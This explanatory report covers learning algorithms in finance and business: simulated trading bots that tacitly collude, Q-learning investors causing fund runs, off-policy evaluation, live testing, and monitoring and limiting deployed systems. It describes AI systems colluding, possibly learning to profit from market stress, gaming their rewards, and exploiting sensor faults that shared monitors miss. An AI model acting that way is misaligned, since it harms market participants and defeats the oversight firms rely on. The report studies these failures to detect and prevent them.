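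To confirm this, Dou and colleagues added unexpected random orders to the market. An extra order about 0.25 percent the size of an informed trader's usual order had no effect on later trading. Extra orders of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 percent each set off a similar burst of aggressive trading that lasted about two periods. When the researchers removed the previous price from the information the traders received, the excess profits disappeared.

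The traders learned this without reasoning about each other. Early on, large orders look best because the other trader is still ordering at random. Once both regularly place large orders, their profits fall, and so do the estimates in their tables. By occasionally exploring, they then find that small orders do better after a moderate price movement. Small orders lead to another moderate movement, so the pattern sustains itself.

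With a typical low level of noise, the traders achieved about 75 percent of the possible gain from full cooperation. This raised their profits by only about 10 percent, because even the full gain is small in this market (in the example, \$1,800 instead of \$1,600).

#### When both make the same mistake

If random orders are large, traders can infer little from the price about what the other trader did, so a price-trigger strategy cannot work. The same is true when there are few price-driven investors. In that case, the market maker concentrates on setting an accurate price, the informed traders have to place small orders to protect their advantage, and random orders account for most of the price movement.

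The traders still earned more than competition would allow, because they wrongly learned that large orders were bad. Suppose random orders move the price in the example by \$5 up or down. While the other trader buys 300 units, an order for 300 earns either \$300 or \$3,300, and an order for 450 either loses \$225 or earns \$4,275. The larger order earns more on average, but its results vary more. After a few unlucky periods, the trader's estimate of that order's profit may fall below the estimate for the smaller order. The trader then stops placing the larger order and never learns that the estimate is too low. An estimate that is too high gets corrected, because the trader keeps placing the order and seeing the results.

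Both traders end up placing small orders for this reason, and each benefits from the other's mistake. Dou and colleagues repeated their test, forcing one trader to order more for one period. That trader earned more and the other lost money, as in the quieter market. This time, though, the other trader did not respond, and the first went back to its small orders.

Giving the software less memory could stop it from learning a price-trigger strategy, but Dou and colleagues warn that this may worsen the shared learning bias. More noise also reduces excess profits that depend on price triggers but increases those that come from the bias.

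### Who pays, and would it last?

Other people in the market lose in both cases. Dou and colleagues found that prices were less accurate when there was more collusion. In the example, the price falls \$6 short of the true value when the traders hold back, compared with \$4 when they compete. The study also found that the market became less *liquid*, meaning that an order of a given size moved the price more. Someone selling shares to pay for a house would get a worse price, despite never having dealt with either trader.

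In the quiet market, the two traders each earned about 54 units of profit per period, nearly all of it from the price-driven investors. They would have earned most of that without colluding, because they knew more than other people. Collusion raised their profits by about 10 percent, so it accounts for roughly 10 of the 108 units that the price-driven investors lost. When random orders were large, noise traders bore part of the losses. The market maker roughly broke even in every case.

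Learning took between 20 million and 50 billion periods, or about three years to more than 8,000 years at one period per second during normal trading hours. Some trading is much faster, and Calvano and colleagues point out that millions of interactions in a financial market could take place within days or even hours. But the traders in this simulation also learn the asset's true value after every period, which real traders usually have to wait for. Dou and colleagues reply that hedge funds often train such systems in simulated markets before using them. The experiment with new partners suggests that part of what a price-trigger system learns this way would not carry over to the real market. A learned tendency to avoid large orders might carry over more easily, because it does not depend on recognising how a particular competitor behaves.

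Another objection is that the traders all used very similar software. In an earlier draft, Dou and colleagues say that this similarity helps collusion but is not necessary for it. They suggest that firms could end up with similar software in practice if they build on the same underlying models. They also argue that no firm would want to introduce a better algorithm, because the others would follow and everyone's profits would shrink.

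That last argument is doubtful where profits depend on a shared mistake. A firm that tried larger orders would earn more immediately, and its competitors' software would not retaliate. The only risk would be that competitors might eventually upgrade their software. Calvano and colleagues similarly argue that firms would quickly drop pricing software that performs far below its potential. Profits backed by a threat of retaliation seem more likely to last, because a firm that tests a more aggressive approach will lose money.

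### Does this count as collusion?

In ordinary language, collusion involves a secret agreement. In the Bloomberg column *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects that Dou and colleagues use the word hundreds of times while denying any agreement, communication or intent.

Many economists use the word "collusion" more broadly. Calvano and colleagues require a system of rewards and punishments that gives each firm a reason to keep prices high. Their pricing programs meet this definition, and so do trading programs that learn price triggers. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that trading programs that share a learning bias do not meet it. Their own definition requires only that profits exceed the competitive level and that any trader could gain for one period at the others' expense by trading more.

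Brown is right that the word suggests wrongdoing, which none of these simulations shows. But a customer who pays \$1.78 instead of \$1.47 is equally worse off whether two managers agreed on the price or two programs arrived at it by trial and error. The distinction matters more to the firms, because competition law usually requires an agreement (a later section covers responsibility without human intent). It also matters for choosing a remedy, since a trading program that is making a mistake may only need more exploration.

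### A run on a sound fund

The bias that increased the simulated traders' profits can also cause investors to lose money. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, May 2026), a European Central Bank research bulletin, describes what happened when learning systems had to decide whether to take their money out of an investment fund.

The fund has 50 investors with one share each, and 30 of them can choose to leave early. An investor who redeems a share gets 1 immediately. To pay out 1, the fund must sell assets worth 1.25, because a hurried sale fetches a poor price, and the remaining investors bear that cost. If $W$ investors redeem, each one who stays receives

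$$\frac{50-1.25\,W}{50-W}\times 2\theta$$

where $\theta$ measures how well the fund's investments are doing, on a scale up to 1. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.6. If nobody redeems, staying pays 1.2. If the other 29 all redeem, staying pays only about 0.79. Each investor should therefore do whatever the others do, which is how a run on a bank can start. Below 0.5 it is always better to redeem, and above about 0.77 it is always better to stay, even if everyone else leaves.

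In this version, the Q-learning investors all redeemed when $\theta$ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher, so they avoided most of the runs that were possible in theory.

The researchers then added a risk of default. The fund did well with probability $\theta$ and otherwise failed, paying nothing to investors who had stayed. The average payoff did not change, so an investor who cared only about averages would have behaved as before. But the Q-learning investors redeemed far too often, even when the fund was so strong that staying was better whatever the others did. With $\theta$ at 0.9, for example, everyone would receive 1.8 on average by staying, compared with 1 by redeeming. For most values of $\theta$, all the learners ended up redeeming. Staying was fully stable only when $\theta$ was 1 and the fund could not fail.

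Anand and colleagues attribute this to the *hot stove effect*, named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either. Suppose staying invested pays 1.5 with an 80 percent chance and otherwise 0, for an average of 1.2, while redeeming always pays 1. A learner that has correctly estimated the value of staying at 1.2 then stays and gets 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, its new estimate is halfway between 1.2 and 0, which is 0.6, so redeeming now looks better. If the learner no longer explores, it will never stay again and never get the good results that would correct the estimate.

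The experiment used a learning rate of 0.1, so each loss changed the estimate less. One loss would reduce it from 1.2 to 1.08, and a second in a row would bring it below 1. But each learner went through 500,000 rounds, so unlucky streaks were bound to occur, and by the end it was exploring less than 1 percent of the time.

A single investor could make this mistake, but it does more damage with 30 investors because each one who leaves forces the fund to sell assets and reduces what the others receive for staying. The same kind of learning error made the simulated traders richer as a group by leading them to hold back large orders, but here it leaves every investor worse off.

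### Do language models behave better?

The researchers gave the same decision to 30 copies of DeepSeek's R1, a 2025 language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The copies calculated the average payoff and largely ignored the added risk of default. All 30 stayed in the fund when it was clearly strong and redeemed when it was clearly weak.

They had more trouble at intermediate values of $\theta$, where the right choice depends on what others will do. With $\theta$ at 0.55, copies given identical instructions reached different conclusions. Some expected the other copies to stay, so they stayed too. Others assumed the worst or treated both outcomes as equally likely, and redeemed. The resulting partial withdrawal would be difficult to predict.

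Once each investor received a slightly different, imprecise estimate of the fund's strength, the language models all reasoned that everyone would redeem below some threshold, and their decisions closely matched economic theory. With these estimates and no risk of default, the Q-learning investors redeemed more often than theory predicts, but in the middle range some stayed while others left, so the small differences in information helped to prevent a complete run.

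The language models had an advantage in this comparison because their instructions included the payoff formula and the fund's strength (or an estimate of it), while the Q-learning investors had to learn from their own results. A real investor who leaves a fund can usually see later whether it failed. A learner that used this information to update its estimate of the value of staying could recover from an unlucky streak. The experiment is therefore a strong warning about systems that learn only from the results of their own choices, but weaker evidence about trading software in general.

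### Could software learn to profit from a crisis?

In April 2025 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* raised the more serious possibility that trading models with more autonomy might learn that they earn more during market stress, and then act in ways that make it more likely. They might also exploit weaknesses in other firms' strategies in ways that amplify price movements. The Bank adds that manipulation or collusion could emerge without the human manager intending or knowing about it.

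If a fund's software earns most when prices swing widely, it will learn to favour any action that widens the swings. This would be an example of the problem in the previous section, where a system raises its reward by changing its own environment.

The Bank presents this only as a future possibility. Simulations offer limited support. Anand and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yang in which Q-learning set off attacks on a simulated currency. In such an attack, traders sell a currency until its government can no longer defend the exchange rate. The study had only two traders, in a model built to examine such attacks. It shows that a system can find this kind of opportunity by trial and error, but a real system would also need enough money to move the market and would have to get past the firm's trading limits and the authorities that watch for manipulation.

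The Bank's other concern is that if many firms use the same few models or data sources, they may hold similar investments and try to sell them at the same time, even if none of them uses a harmful strategy. Suppose ten funds each plan to sell \$100 million of the same bonds if prices fall by 5 percent. The plan may be sensible for any one fund, but if all ten follow it, they sell \$1 billion of bonds at once and push the price down further. The Bank also says AI could reduce this risk, for example by helping firms prepare for price falls so that fewer are forced to sell.

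A year later the Bank was running its own simulations to study the question. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank, in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, rejected the committee's view that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. The tests focus on herding, and the Bank is also working with authorities abroad to understand how AI agents might affect trading. A single firm would find this hard to test because it can simulate its own sales but does not know what its competitors' software will do when prices fall. Anand and colleagues suggest that markets may also need tools such as automatic trading halts, which a later section covers.

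## How can a firm tell whether a new policy is better before relying on it?

A firm can test a new policy in several ways, each riskier for customers than the last. It can study records of past decisions, run the policy in a simulator, let it make decisions that nobody carries out, try it on a small share of customers, and finally switch it on for a whole market. The early tests are cheap and safe, but they depend on assumptions about what would have happened if the firm had acted differently.

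### Why accuracy is not enough

Firms usually test a predictive model on *held-out data*, records they didn't use to train it. Suppose a shop's model predicts purchases very accurately on such data, and the shop sends discounts to the customers it rates most likely to buy. Regular customers buy 90 percent of the time without a discount and 91 percent of the time with one. Occasional customers buy 20 percent of the time without a discount and 40 percent with one. The model correctly ranks the regular customers first, so 100 discounts produce one extra sale, whereas sending them to occasional customers would have produced 20.

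*Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about the models that rank advertisements at Meta: accuracy on past data does not estimate the value of the actions a new policy would take. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) cites research in which acting on good predictions of failure can still lower the overall success rate, because some interventions spoil attempts that would have succeeded.

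### Estimating from past decisions

*Off-policy evaluation* means estimating how a new policy would perform from decisions that an older one made. The *logging policy*, $\mu$, is the policy that was running when the firm recorded those decisions, and the *propensity* is the probability it gave to the action it took. For a new policy $\pi$ and $n$ recorded decisions, the importance-weighted estimate is

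$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\mu(a_i\mid s_i)}\,r_i$$

As in YouTube's recommender, each reward counts for more if the new policy would take that action more often than the old one did. To see why this works, take a single situation $s$. The old policy takes action $a$ with probability $\mu(a\mid s)$, so the weighted reward averages

$$\sum_a \mu(a\mid s)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid s,a]=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid s,a]$$

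The old policy's probabilities cancel, which leaves the average reward under the new policy.

Suppose an old policy made 1,000 decisions, choosing action B at random with probability 0.1. It chose B 100 times, and 20 of those decisions succeeded. For a new policy that always chooses B, the ratio is 1/0.1, or 10, for those 100 decisions and 0 for the rest. The new policy's estimated success rate is 20 × 10 / 1,000, or 0.20.

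In this case the firm could have divided 20 by 100. The weights matter when the old policy favoured certain customers. Suppose it gave B to 400 of 500 loyal customers, and 160 of those 400 (40 percent) responded. It also gave B to 100 of 500 new customers, and 10 of those 100 (10 percent) responded. The raw success rate is 170 out of 500, or 34 percent. Weighting each loyal customer's response by 1.25 and each new customer's by 5 gives (160 × 1.25 + 10 × 5) / 1,000, or 25 percent, which is the correct figure for giving B to everyone.

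This estimate is much less precise than one from a direct trial of the same size. In the first example, each weighted reward is 10 with probability 0.02 and otherwise 0, so its variance is 100 × 0.02 − 0.2² = 1.96. The standard error over 1,000 decisions is $\sqrt{1.96/1000}$, or about 0.044, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 29 percent. If the firm had tried B on 1,000 customers directly, the standard error would have been about 0.013. The firm would need more than 12,000 logged decisions to match that precision.

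The estimate is more precise if the old policy tried B often. With the same 1,000 decisions, the standard error would be 0.019 if it had chosen B half the time and 0.14 if it had chosen B once in a hundred. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) therefore treats the old (logging) policy's probabilities of choosing each option as something to plan in advance. A firm that expects to consider B next year can try it a little more often now, though some current customers will be worse off.

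A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. If B had by chance come up 120 times, with 24 successes, the basic formula would give 0.24, while the variant would still give 0.20. *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (2026) explains that the variant lowers variance but introduces a bias, which vanishes as the data grow.

### Adding a model of the reward

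Another approach is to train a model $\hat r(s,a)$ to predict the reward of each action and average its predictions for the actions that the new policy would take. This avoids large weights, but any error in the model goes straight into the estimate. *Doubly robust estimation* combines the two:

$$\hat V_{DR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat r(s_i,\pi)+\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\mu(a_i\mid s_i)}\bigl(r_i-\hat r(s_i,a_i)\bigr)\right]$$

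Here $\hat r(s_i,\pi)$ is the predicted reward under the new policy. The second term uses the model's errors on recorded decisions to correct its predictions.

Suppose the model predicts that B succeeds 25 percent of the time. That means 25 successes among the 100 customers who received B, but there were only 20. Multiplying the difference of −5 by the weight of 10 and dividing by all 1,000 customers gives a correction of −0.05, which brings the estimate back to 0.20. The method works if either the model or the propensities are right. If the model is right, its errors average out to zero whatever the weights are, and if the propensities are right, the correction removes the model's bias.

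The doubly robust estimate also limits the error when the propensities and the outcome model are both somewhat wrong. If the firm mistakenly believes that the old policy chose B 20 percent of the time, the weight falls to 5 and the basic estimate drops to 0.10. The doubly robust estimate is 0.25 − 0.025, or 0.225. Such mistakes are common when a firm has to reconstruct propensities afterwards. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) found that importance weighting was off by more than 10 percent in 6.3 percent of cases with the true propensities, and in 37 to 63 percent of cases with reconstructed ones, depending on the method of reconstruction.

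### Untried actions and long sequences

If the old policy never chose B, the log contains no rewards for B, and the ratio would require dividing by zero. More data from that policy will not help. A reward model will still estimate B's reward, but only by extrapolating from other actions. Gauci and colleagues warn that learning systems can assign unrealistic values to combinations of situation and action missing from their data. A new policy trained on the same log may choose B because of such an error, and a reward model with the same error would then overestimate B's reward too.

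Sequences of decisions cause a different problem. What happens at step $t$ depends on all the actions up to that point, so the weight becomes a product:

$$w_t=\prod_{k=0}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_k\mid s_k)}{\mu(a_k\mid s_k)}$$

Suppose the old policy chose between two actions by coin toss at every step, and the new policy always takes the first action. After ten steps, about one recorded sequence in 1,024 matches the new policy, and that sequence gets a weight of 1,024. After 40 steps, about one in a trillion matches.

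Rawat simulated a shop that offers each of 40 customers in turn one of six discounts, from 0 to 25 percent. Customers compare each offer with the average of earlier ones, so a large discount makes later, smaller ones less attractive. The best of the six candidate policies offered no discounts, except when it explored at random. The log contained 500 sequences of random discounts, but its effective sample size for the best policy was about 1.5. This is $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, where $w$ is the importance weight of each sequence, so nearly all the weight fell on one or two sequences.

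An estimate from a learned value function needs no such weights, but it failed because most of the situations that the best policy would meet were rare in the log. Random discounts keep the average discount near the middle of the range, whereas a policy that rarely discounts keeps it low. Three quarters of the situations that the best policy would meet had a lower average discount than 99 percent of those in the log. The estimated ranking of the six policies barely correlated with the true one (−0.04). When the log instead came from seven past pricing policies, each used for whole sequences, the correlation rose to 0.70. Trying every action at random is therefore not enough if some situations arise only after a long run of similar actions.

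### What the firm has to record

These calculations are possible only if the firm recorded the right information at the time. Facebook's Horizon platform, which trained the notification policy described earlier, uses these fields:

| Recorded with each decision | Use in evaluation |
|---|---|
| Sequence identifier and position | Puts decisions in order, so that ratios multiply correctly |
| Features of the situation | Show what the new policy would have done |
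| Action taken and its probability | Supply the denominator of the ratio |
| Other possible actions | Show what else the policy could have chosen |
| Several outcome measures, kept separate | Allow a separate estimate for each one |

The last row is useful when the reward is in doubt. Horizon calculates the reward later, as a weighted sum of separate measures, so engineers can change the weights without collecting new data. They can also see whether a policy with a better total does worse on one measure. Because rewards arrive late, product teams attach a unique key to each record to match the reward to the decision.

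Horizon runs several estimators automatically during training. On one Facebook dataset, the estimators predicted that a new policy would earn 1.5 to 1.8 times the reward of the old one. Such estimates let engineers discard weak policies without testing them live.

Some systems cannot supply these probabilities. At Meta, auctions, filters and business rules act after the ranking model, and nobody records how likely each advertisement was to pass all of them. Malmir and colleagues instead estimated the ratios between different policies' probabilities by training a classifier to tell which policy had chosen an advertisement. They tested several methods on five new policies that had each served live traffic, so the true click rates were known. Across 50 random samples of the data, the most successful method picked the best policy 44 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.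 Importance weighting alone estimated click rates to within about 4 percent but picked the best policy only 24 percent of the time, because the policies' click rates were so close. Offline estimates are probably better at rejecting bad policies than at choosing between two good ones.

### When the simulator leaves something out

A simulator can test actions that the old policy never took, but its results are only as accurate as its model of the world. *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues, 2024) reports three live trials at a large online retailer. The first tested an ordering policy that Madeka and colleagues had trained in a simulator that replayed past demand. The simulator assumed that every order arrived complete, in one delivery, after an uncertain delay. But suppliers often split deliveries or sent only part of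 an order, and the retailer's software rounded orders to meet suppliers' minimum quantities and case sizes.

For the later trials, the researchers trained a model on past orders to predict how much would arrive each week, added it to the simulator, and trained a new policy there. Each trial lasted several months, covered thousands of products and compared the learned policy with the retailer's existing base-stock rule:

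| | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries in the simulator | Always complete | Split or partial | Split or partial |
| Reward | No significant change | +3.5% | +2.7% |
| Stock held | −15.2% | +11.1% | +3.3% |
| Quantity ordered | +31.1% | −7.2% | No significant change |
| Sales | No significant change | +3.4% | +1.8% |

Some evidence suggests that the better simulator led to the improvement. In trial 1 the policy ordered 31.1 percent more, yet the retailer held less stock and sold about the same amount. Many of the extra units may have arrived late or not at all, which the first simulator could not represent. When the researchers ran both learned policies in the new simulator, with the base-stock rule's reward set at 100, the old policy scored 109.6 and the new one 117.8.

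But that comparison favours the new policy, which was trained in the same simulator used to score it. The live trials compared the two learned policies only with the existing rule, not with each other. The new policy also held more stock, which may explain some of the extra sales. The trials show that the new policy beat the existing rule, but they don't isolate the cause.

The simulated gain of 17.8 percent was also at least five times the live gains. The comparison is rough because the conditions differed, but a manager who had budgeted for the simulated gain would have fallen well short of it.

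Andaz and colleagues also used the live trials to check the simulator. Its delivery model was trained on orders placed under the old rule, so it might have failed when a new policy ordered unusual amounts. In trial 3, the model's forecasts were about as accurate for products under the new policy as for the others. But its forecasts of total deliveries had become less accurate for both groups since earlier tests, so the simulator would need regular updates.

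### Running in the shadow

In *shadow running*, the firm feeds live data to the new policy and records what it would do, while the old policy keeps making the real decisions. This can reveal missing inputs, slow responses and absurd actions, such as an order for 15,000 kettles instead of 150, before they affect customers.

A shadow test cannot show what the new policy's actions would achieve, and it can mislead when each decision affects the next. Suppose the old policy lets the kettle warehouse run low every Monday, and the new policy would order 200 kettles each time. After four weeks, the shadow record shows orders for 800 kettles. But if the first 200 had arrived, the new policy might have ordered none the following week.

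Shadow records can also help a firm judge an offline estimate, because they show what share of each candidate's actions the log hardly covers. Malmir and colleagues prove that if that share is at most $c$ for every candidate and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then even with unlimited data, choosing the policy with the best estimate could lose up to $2c$ in average reward. If $c$ is 3 percent, the possible loss is 0.06, which is large for a firm whose success rate is 0.20. They recommend live tests when the possible loss is more than the firm will accept.

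### Small releases

The next step is an *A/B test*, in which the firm applies the new policy to a small, randomly chosen share of customers and compares their results with those of the rest. This limits the harm a bad policy can do and measures actual results. YouTube and Facebook both released learned policies to a small part of their traffic first.

A limited release may be too small to detect a realistic improvement. Rawat finds that gains in live systems are typically about one or two percent. A firm needs about 157,000 decisions in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 20 to 20.4 percent, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. A test on 1,000 customers could reveal a severe failure but would provide almost no evidence about a gain of this size.

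Sometimes a firm cannot randomise customers. Legal restrictions prevented Tmall from charging different customers different prices at the same time, so it compared products instead. If, for example, profit rises by 8 percent on products with learned prices and by 5 percent on similar products without them, a firm can credit the policy with about 3 percentage points. This assumes that profit on both groups of products would otherwise have changed by the same percentage.

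### When customers share drivers or stock

An A/B test gives a valid comparison only if the treatment of one group does not affect the other, and in a market with shared resources it often does. Suppose a city has 100 free drivers and 120 passengers, with 60 passengers in each group. When both groups are under the old policy, each gets 50 rides. The new policy finds drivers faster, so the group that receives it gets 60 rides and leaves 40 for the other. The test shows a 50 percent advantage, but if the firm gives the new policy to everyone, there will still be only 100 rides. The same problem arises when customers with a discount buy the last kettles and leave none for the comparison group.

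The error can also hide a real benefit. Azagirre and colleagues explain that if Lyft had used its new matching system for half of its users, the other half would have benefited too, because the system would have spread drivers better across the city. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) describes a job site that tests a change on half of its job seekers. Every employer receives applications from both halves, so comparing employers would show no effect, however large the true effect was.

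A *switchback experiment* avoids this by turning a policy on and off for a whole market in alternating periods. In a simplified version of Lyft's design, the week is divided into two-hour blocks, and a random draw decides which hour of each block uses the new system. The following week reverses every assignment, so each city has one Monday at 8 am with the system and one without it. Lyft compared the hours with and without the system, discarding data from just before and after each switch.

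The system took time to have its full effect because it could move drivers downtown only by giving them passengers who were going there. Most measures took two to three hours to settle after a switch. Lyft concluded that it needed periods of more than four hours, unusually long for the company. Longer periods meant fewer comparisons per week, so the test ran for a month across all its locations.

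Switching between policies too quickly can even reverse the result. Suppose a policy adds five rides in each hour it runs by using drivers who will be needed in the next hour, which then loses eight. If the policy runs every other hour, the "on" hours show five extra rides and the "off" hours show eight fewer, so the policy appears to add 13 rides an hour. If it runs all the time, every hour loses three. Collecting more data would only make the firm more confident in the wrong answer. *Design-Aware Variance Reduction for Switchback Experiments* (2026) found in simulations that when effects carried over between periods, more precise methods were more likely to give a high-confidence result in the wrong direction.

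*Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) describes period length as a trade-off, because frequent switching balances the two policies better over time. A firm can check its choice against the data with a method from *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026), which tests whether effects last beyond a given number of periods but gives only a minimum for how long they last. DiDi's test, described earlier, used three-hour periods. If its markets took as long to settle as Lyft's, much of its data came from the transition between policies, and the results may misstate the lasting effect.

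### What short tests miss

A trading policy that loses a fortune on one day in 250, like the earlier example, has an 89 percent chance of passing a 30-day test without such a loss. Passing is weak evidence, because a policy that failed on nearly one day in ten would still pass 5 percent of the time. The firm would need about 750 days without a failure to rule out a failure rate above one in 250 with 95 percent confidence.

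Seasons matter for the same reason. Rawat describes trials of a learned cooling system in two buildings. In each trial, the system alternated daily with the existing controller for about three months. Both trials ran in mild weather, and the system saved more energy when temperatures and demand were lower. The results are therefore a poor guide to its performance in a heatwave.

People may also take longer to react than the test lasts. During Lyft's experiment, drivers could work under both systems in the same week. If the new system had made the job less attractive and some drivers had quit two months later, a comparison between hours would not have revealed this effect. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design* considers switchbacks unsuitable for measuring how employers or video creators respond, because they adjust over days and the effects of one period carry into the next. A firm can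 learn more about slow reactions by keeping entire cities on different policies for months, but it will have few cities to compare.

A test also covers only the versions of a policy that ran during it. On the first day of its test, Facebook's notification policy only matched the system it was meant to replace, but it pulled ahead over several days of retraining. The final result therefore reflected a series of policies and the procedure that produced them, and the same procedure could produce a worse policy from next month's data.

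## How do firms monitor, limit and stop a running system?

Tests before release don't catch every problem, so firms also monitor the running system, limit what it can do and keep a way to take it out of use. The most detailed public account of these controls comes from trials in two air-conditioned buildings. Trading firms describe theirs only in general terms, and much of the published work on monitoring is advice. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, quotes practitioners who repeatedly ask for more guidance on methods.

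### Why a rising reward proves little

A system that learns to cheat its reward gets a higher reward, so firms cannot detect the cheating from the reward alone. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training language models, recommends comparing the reward with things it should not affect. If scores rise while answers keep getting longer or fill up with certain keywords, the model may be exploiting the scoring. It also recommends recording what the model did, not just its score. Such a record can show, for example, that a model ran searches but did not base its answer on them.

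It also helps to split the reward into its parts, as Facebook's records allow. Suppose a notification system earns 1 point per click and loses 0.2 points for each notification it sends. Last month, for every 1,000 people, it sent 500 notifications and got 200 clicks, for a reward of 200 − 100 = 100. This month it sent 300 and got 170 clicks, for a reward of 170 − 60 = 110. The reward rose by 10 percent while clicks fell by 15 percent. The firm may be happy with that trade, but a manager who sees only the total will not know about it. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests this kind of breakdown for finding the cause of misbehaviour that someone has already noticed.

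A breakdown still covers only what the reward measures, so the firm also needs to track outcomes the reward leaves out, such as how many people turn notifications off. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends looking for individual cases where the reward is unusually high but independent checks give it little support. An outside measure becomes less useful if the firm also uses it to choose between versions of the system, because the version it picks may be the one that best exploits the measure's flaws.

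### What each signal can miss

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of actions | The system has started to avoid or overuse an action | A change in who receives each action while the totals stay the same |
| Reward, split into parts | Which part accounts for a change | Anything the reward does not measure |
| Outcomes outside the reward | Harm that the reward omits | Harm that appears months later |
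| Unfamiliar inputs | Conditions that were absent from training | Familiar inputs that now need a different response |
| Error of value estimates | Results that differ from what the system expected | A bad policy whose results the system predicts well |
| Results for each affected group | Losses that an average hides | Groups that the firm does not record |

The mix of actions a system takes is often the quickest sign that its behaviour has changed, because the firm knows at once what the system did. Cursor's staff noticed that Composer was asking too many questions when its edit rate fell. But other controls can hide such a change. At Facebook, a separate controller adjusts how strongly the notification policy must favour sending a notification before it goes out. This keeps the share sent close to the old system's. That share could look normal even if the policy had begun to favour sending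 far more, so staff would have to watch the controller's adjustments instead.

Checks on inputs can fail when the measurements are wrong. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the trials that DeepMind and Google ran in two buildings with the equipment company Trane. Some sensors got stuck on one value, and others drifted slowly and then jumped when someone recalibrated them. In one chiller (a machine that cools water), the sensor read 2°F higher than the main sensor for the building's supply. The system learned to save energy by setting the chiller to 47°F, which gave 45°F on the main sensor, the warmest the rules allowed. But if the main sensor had been the faulty one, the water would have been at 47°F, and a monitor that relied on the same sensor would have shown no breach.

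Low error in value estimates can also be misleading. Early versions of the cooling model predicted accurately without using the settings that the system was supposed to choose. The old controller had rarely varied many of those settings, so the model could predict accurately from weather and demand alone. The engineers therefore wrote tests based on what they knew about the equipment. One test might start with a moment when two chillers were running at low demand, change the number of chillers to one, and check that predicted energy use fell by about the expected amount. The average test result became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model, and the engineers sometimes accepted a larger prediction error to get a better test result.

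Averages can hide losses for particular groups. In DiDi's trial, driver income rose overall but fell in one small city. Separate figures for each group help reveal such losses, though a small group's results vary more by chance.

### An alarm for a falling action rate

A gradual change is easy to overlook because no single reading looks alarming. A *cumulative sum* adds up small shortfalls until they become large enough to investigate. Suppose a coding agent normally edits files in 60 percent of its responses. The firm allows 2 points for ordinary variation, so it counts only shortfalls below 58 percent. If $x_t$ is the rate on day $t$, the running total is

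$$S_t = \max\{0,\ S_{t-1} + (60-2) - x_t\}$$

and the alarm goes off when the total exceeds 10.

| Day | Edit rate | Shortfall below 58 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 55% | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 53% | 5 | 8 |
| 4 | 52% | 6 | 14 |

The fourth reading triggers the alarm. A simpler rule that reacted only to rates below 50 percent would not yet have detected the decline. Because the total cannot fall below zero, a run of unusually high days cannot offset later low days and delay an alarm.

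The right threshold depends on how noisy the readings are. If the true rate stays at 60 percent and each daily figure comes from 400 responses, this alarm will go off by chance about once in ten years. With only 100 responses a day, it will do so about once a month. A firm that ran 50 such alarms, for different products or regions, would then get more than one false alarm a day, and staff might start to ignore them. Doubling the threshold to 20 reduces false alarms to about one every 200 days per alarm, but it also slows detection. After a sudden, lasting drop to 55 percent, the alarm will typically take seven days to go off instead of four.

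An alarm can be correct even when the system is not at fault. Users may have started to ask more questions that need no edits, so someone has to read a sample of the responses.

Outcomes that arrive late are harder to monitor. Suppose customers have returned 2 percent of last week's orders and 5 percent of last month's. The two figures are not comparable, because customers have had less time to return last week's orders. If only 1 percent of last month's orders had come back after one week, the one-week return rate has doubled. The firm should therefore compare orders of the same age and record which version of the policy handled each one. Even then, a result that takes 30 days to appear may come too late for a system that learns quickly. A firm on a five-hour cycle like Composer's could release 144 versions in that time. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer usually gets a user response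 within an hour. They expect longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, because users will judge a finished result.

### Average budgets and hard limits

Monitoring detects a problem after it has begun, so firms also restrict what a system can do. One way is to put a budget into the learning problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}C_t\right]\le d$$

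Here $C_t$ is a cost the firm wants to control, such as trading losses or late deliveries, and $d$ is the budget. The system looks for the policy with the highest reward among those whose expected cost stays within the budget.

Because the budget applies to an average, it permits individual disasters. Suppose a trading firm with \$500,000 of capital sets a budget of \$10,000 a day for expected losses. A policy that loses nothing on 99 days out of 100 and \$900,000 on the other has an expected loss of \$9,000 a day. It satisfies the budget, but the first bad day will bankrupt the firm.

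A common way to train such a system is to subtract a penalty from the reward, so that it maximises $R_t - \lambda C_t$. Training raises $\lambda$ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the average is below. When $\lambda$ is 3, the system will accept one more unit of cost if that brings more than 3 units of reward. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes one real-world energy project that used this method.

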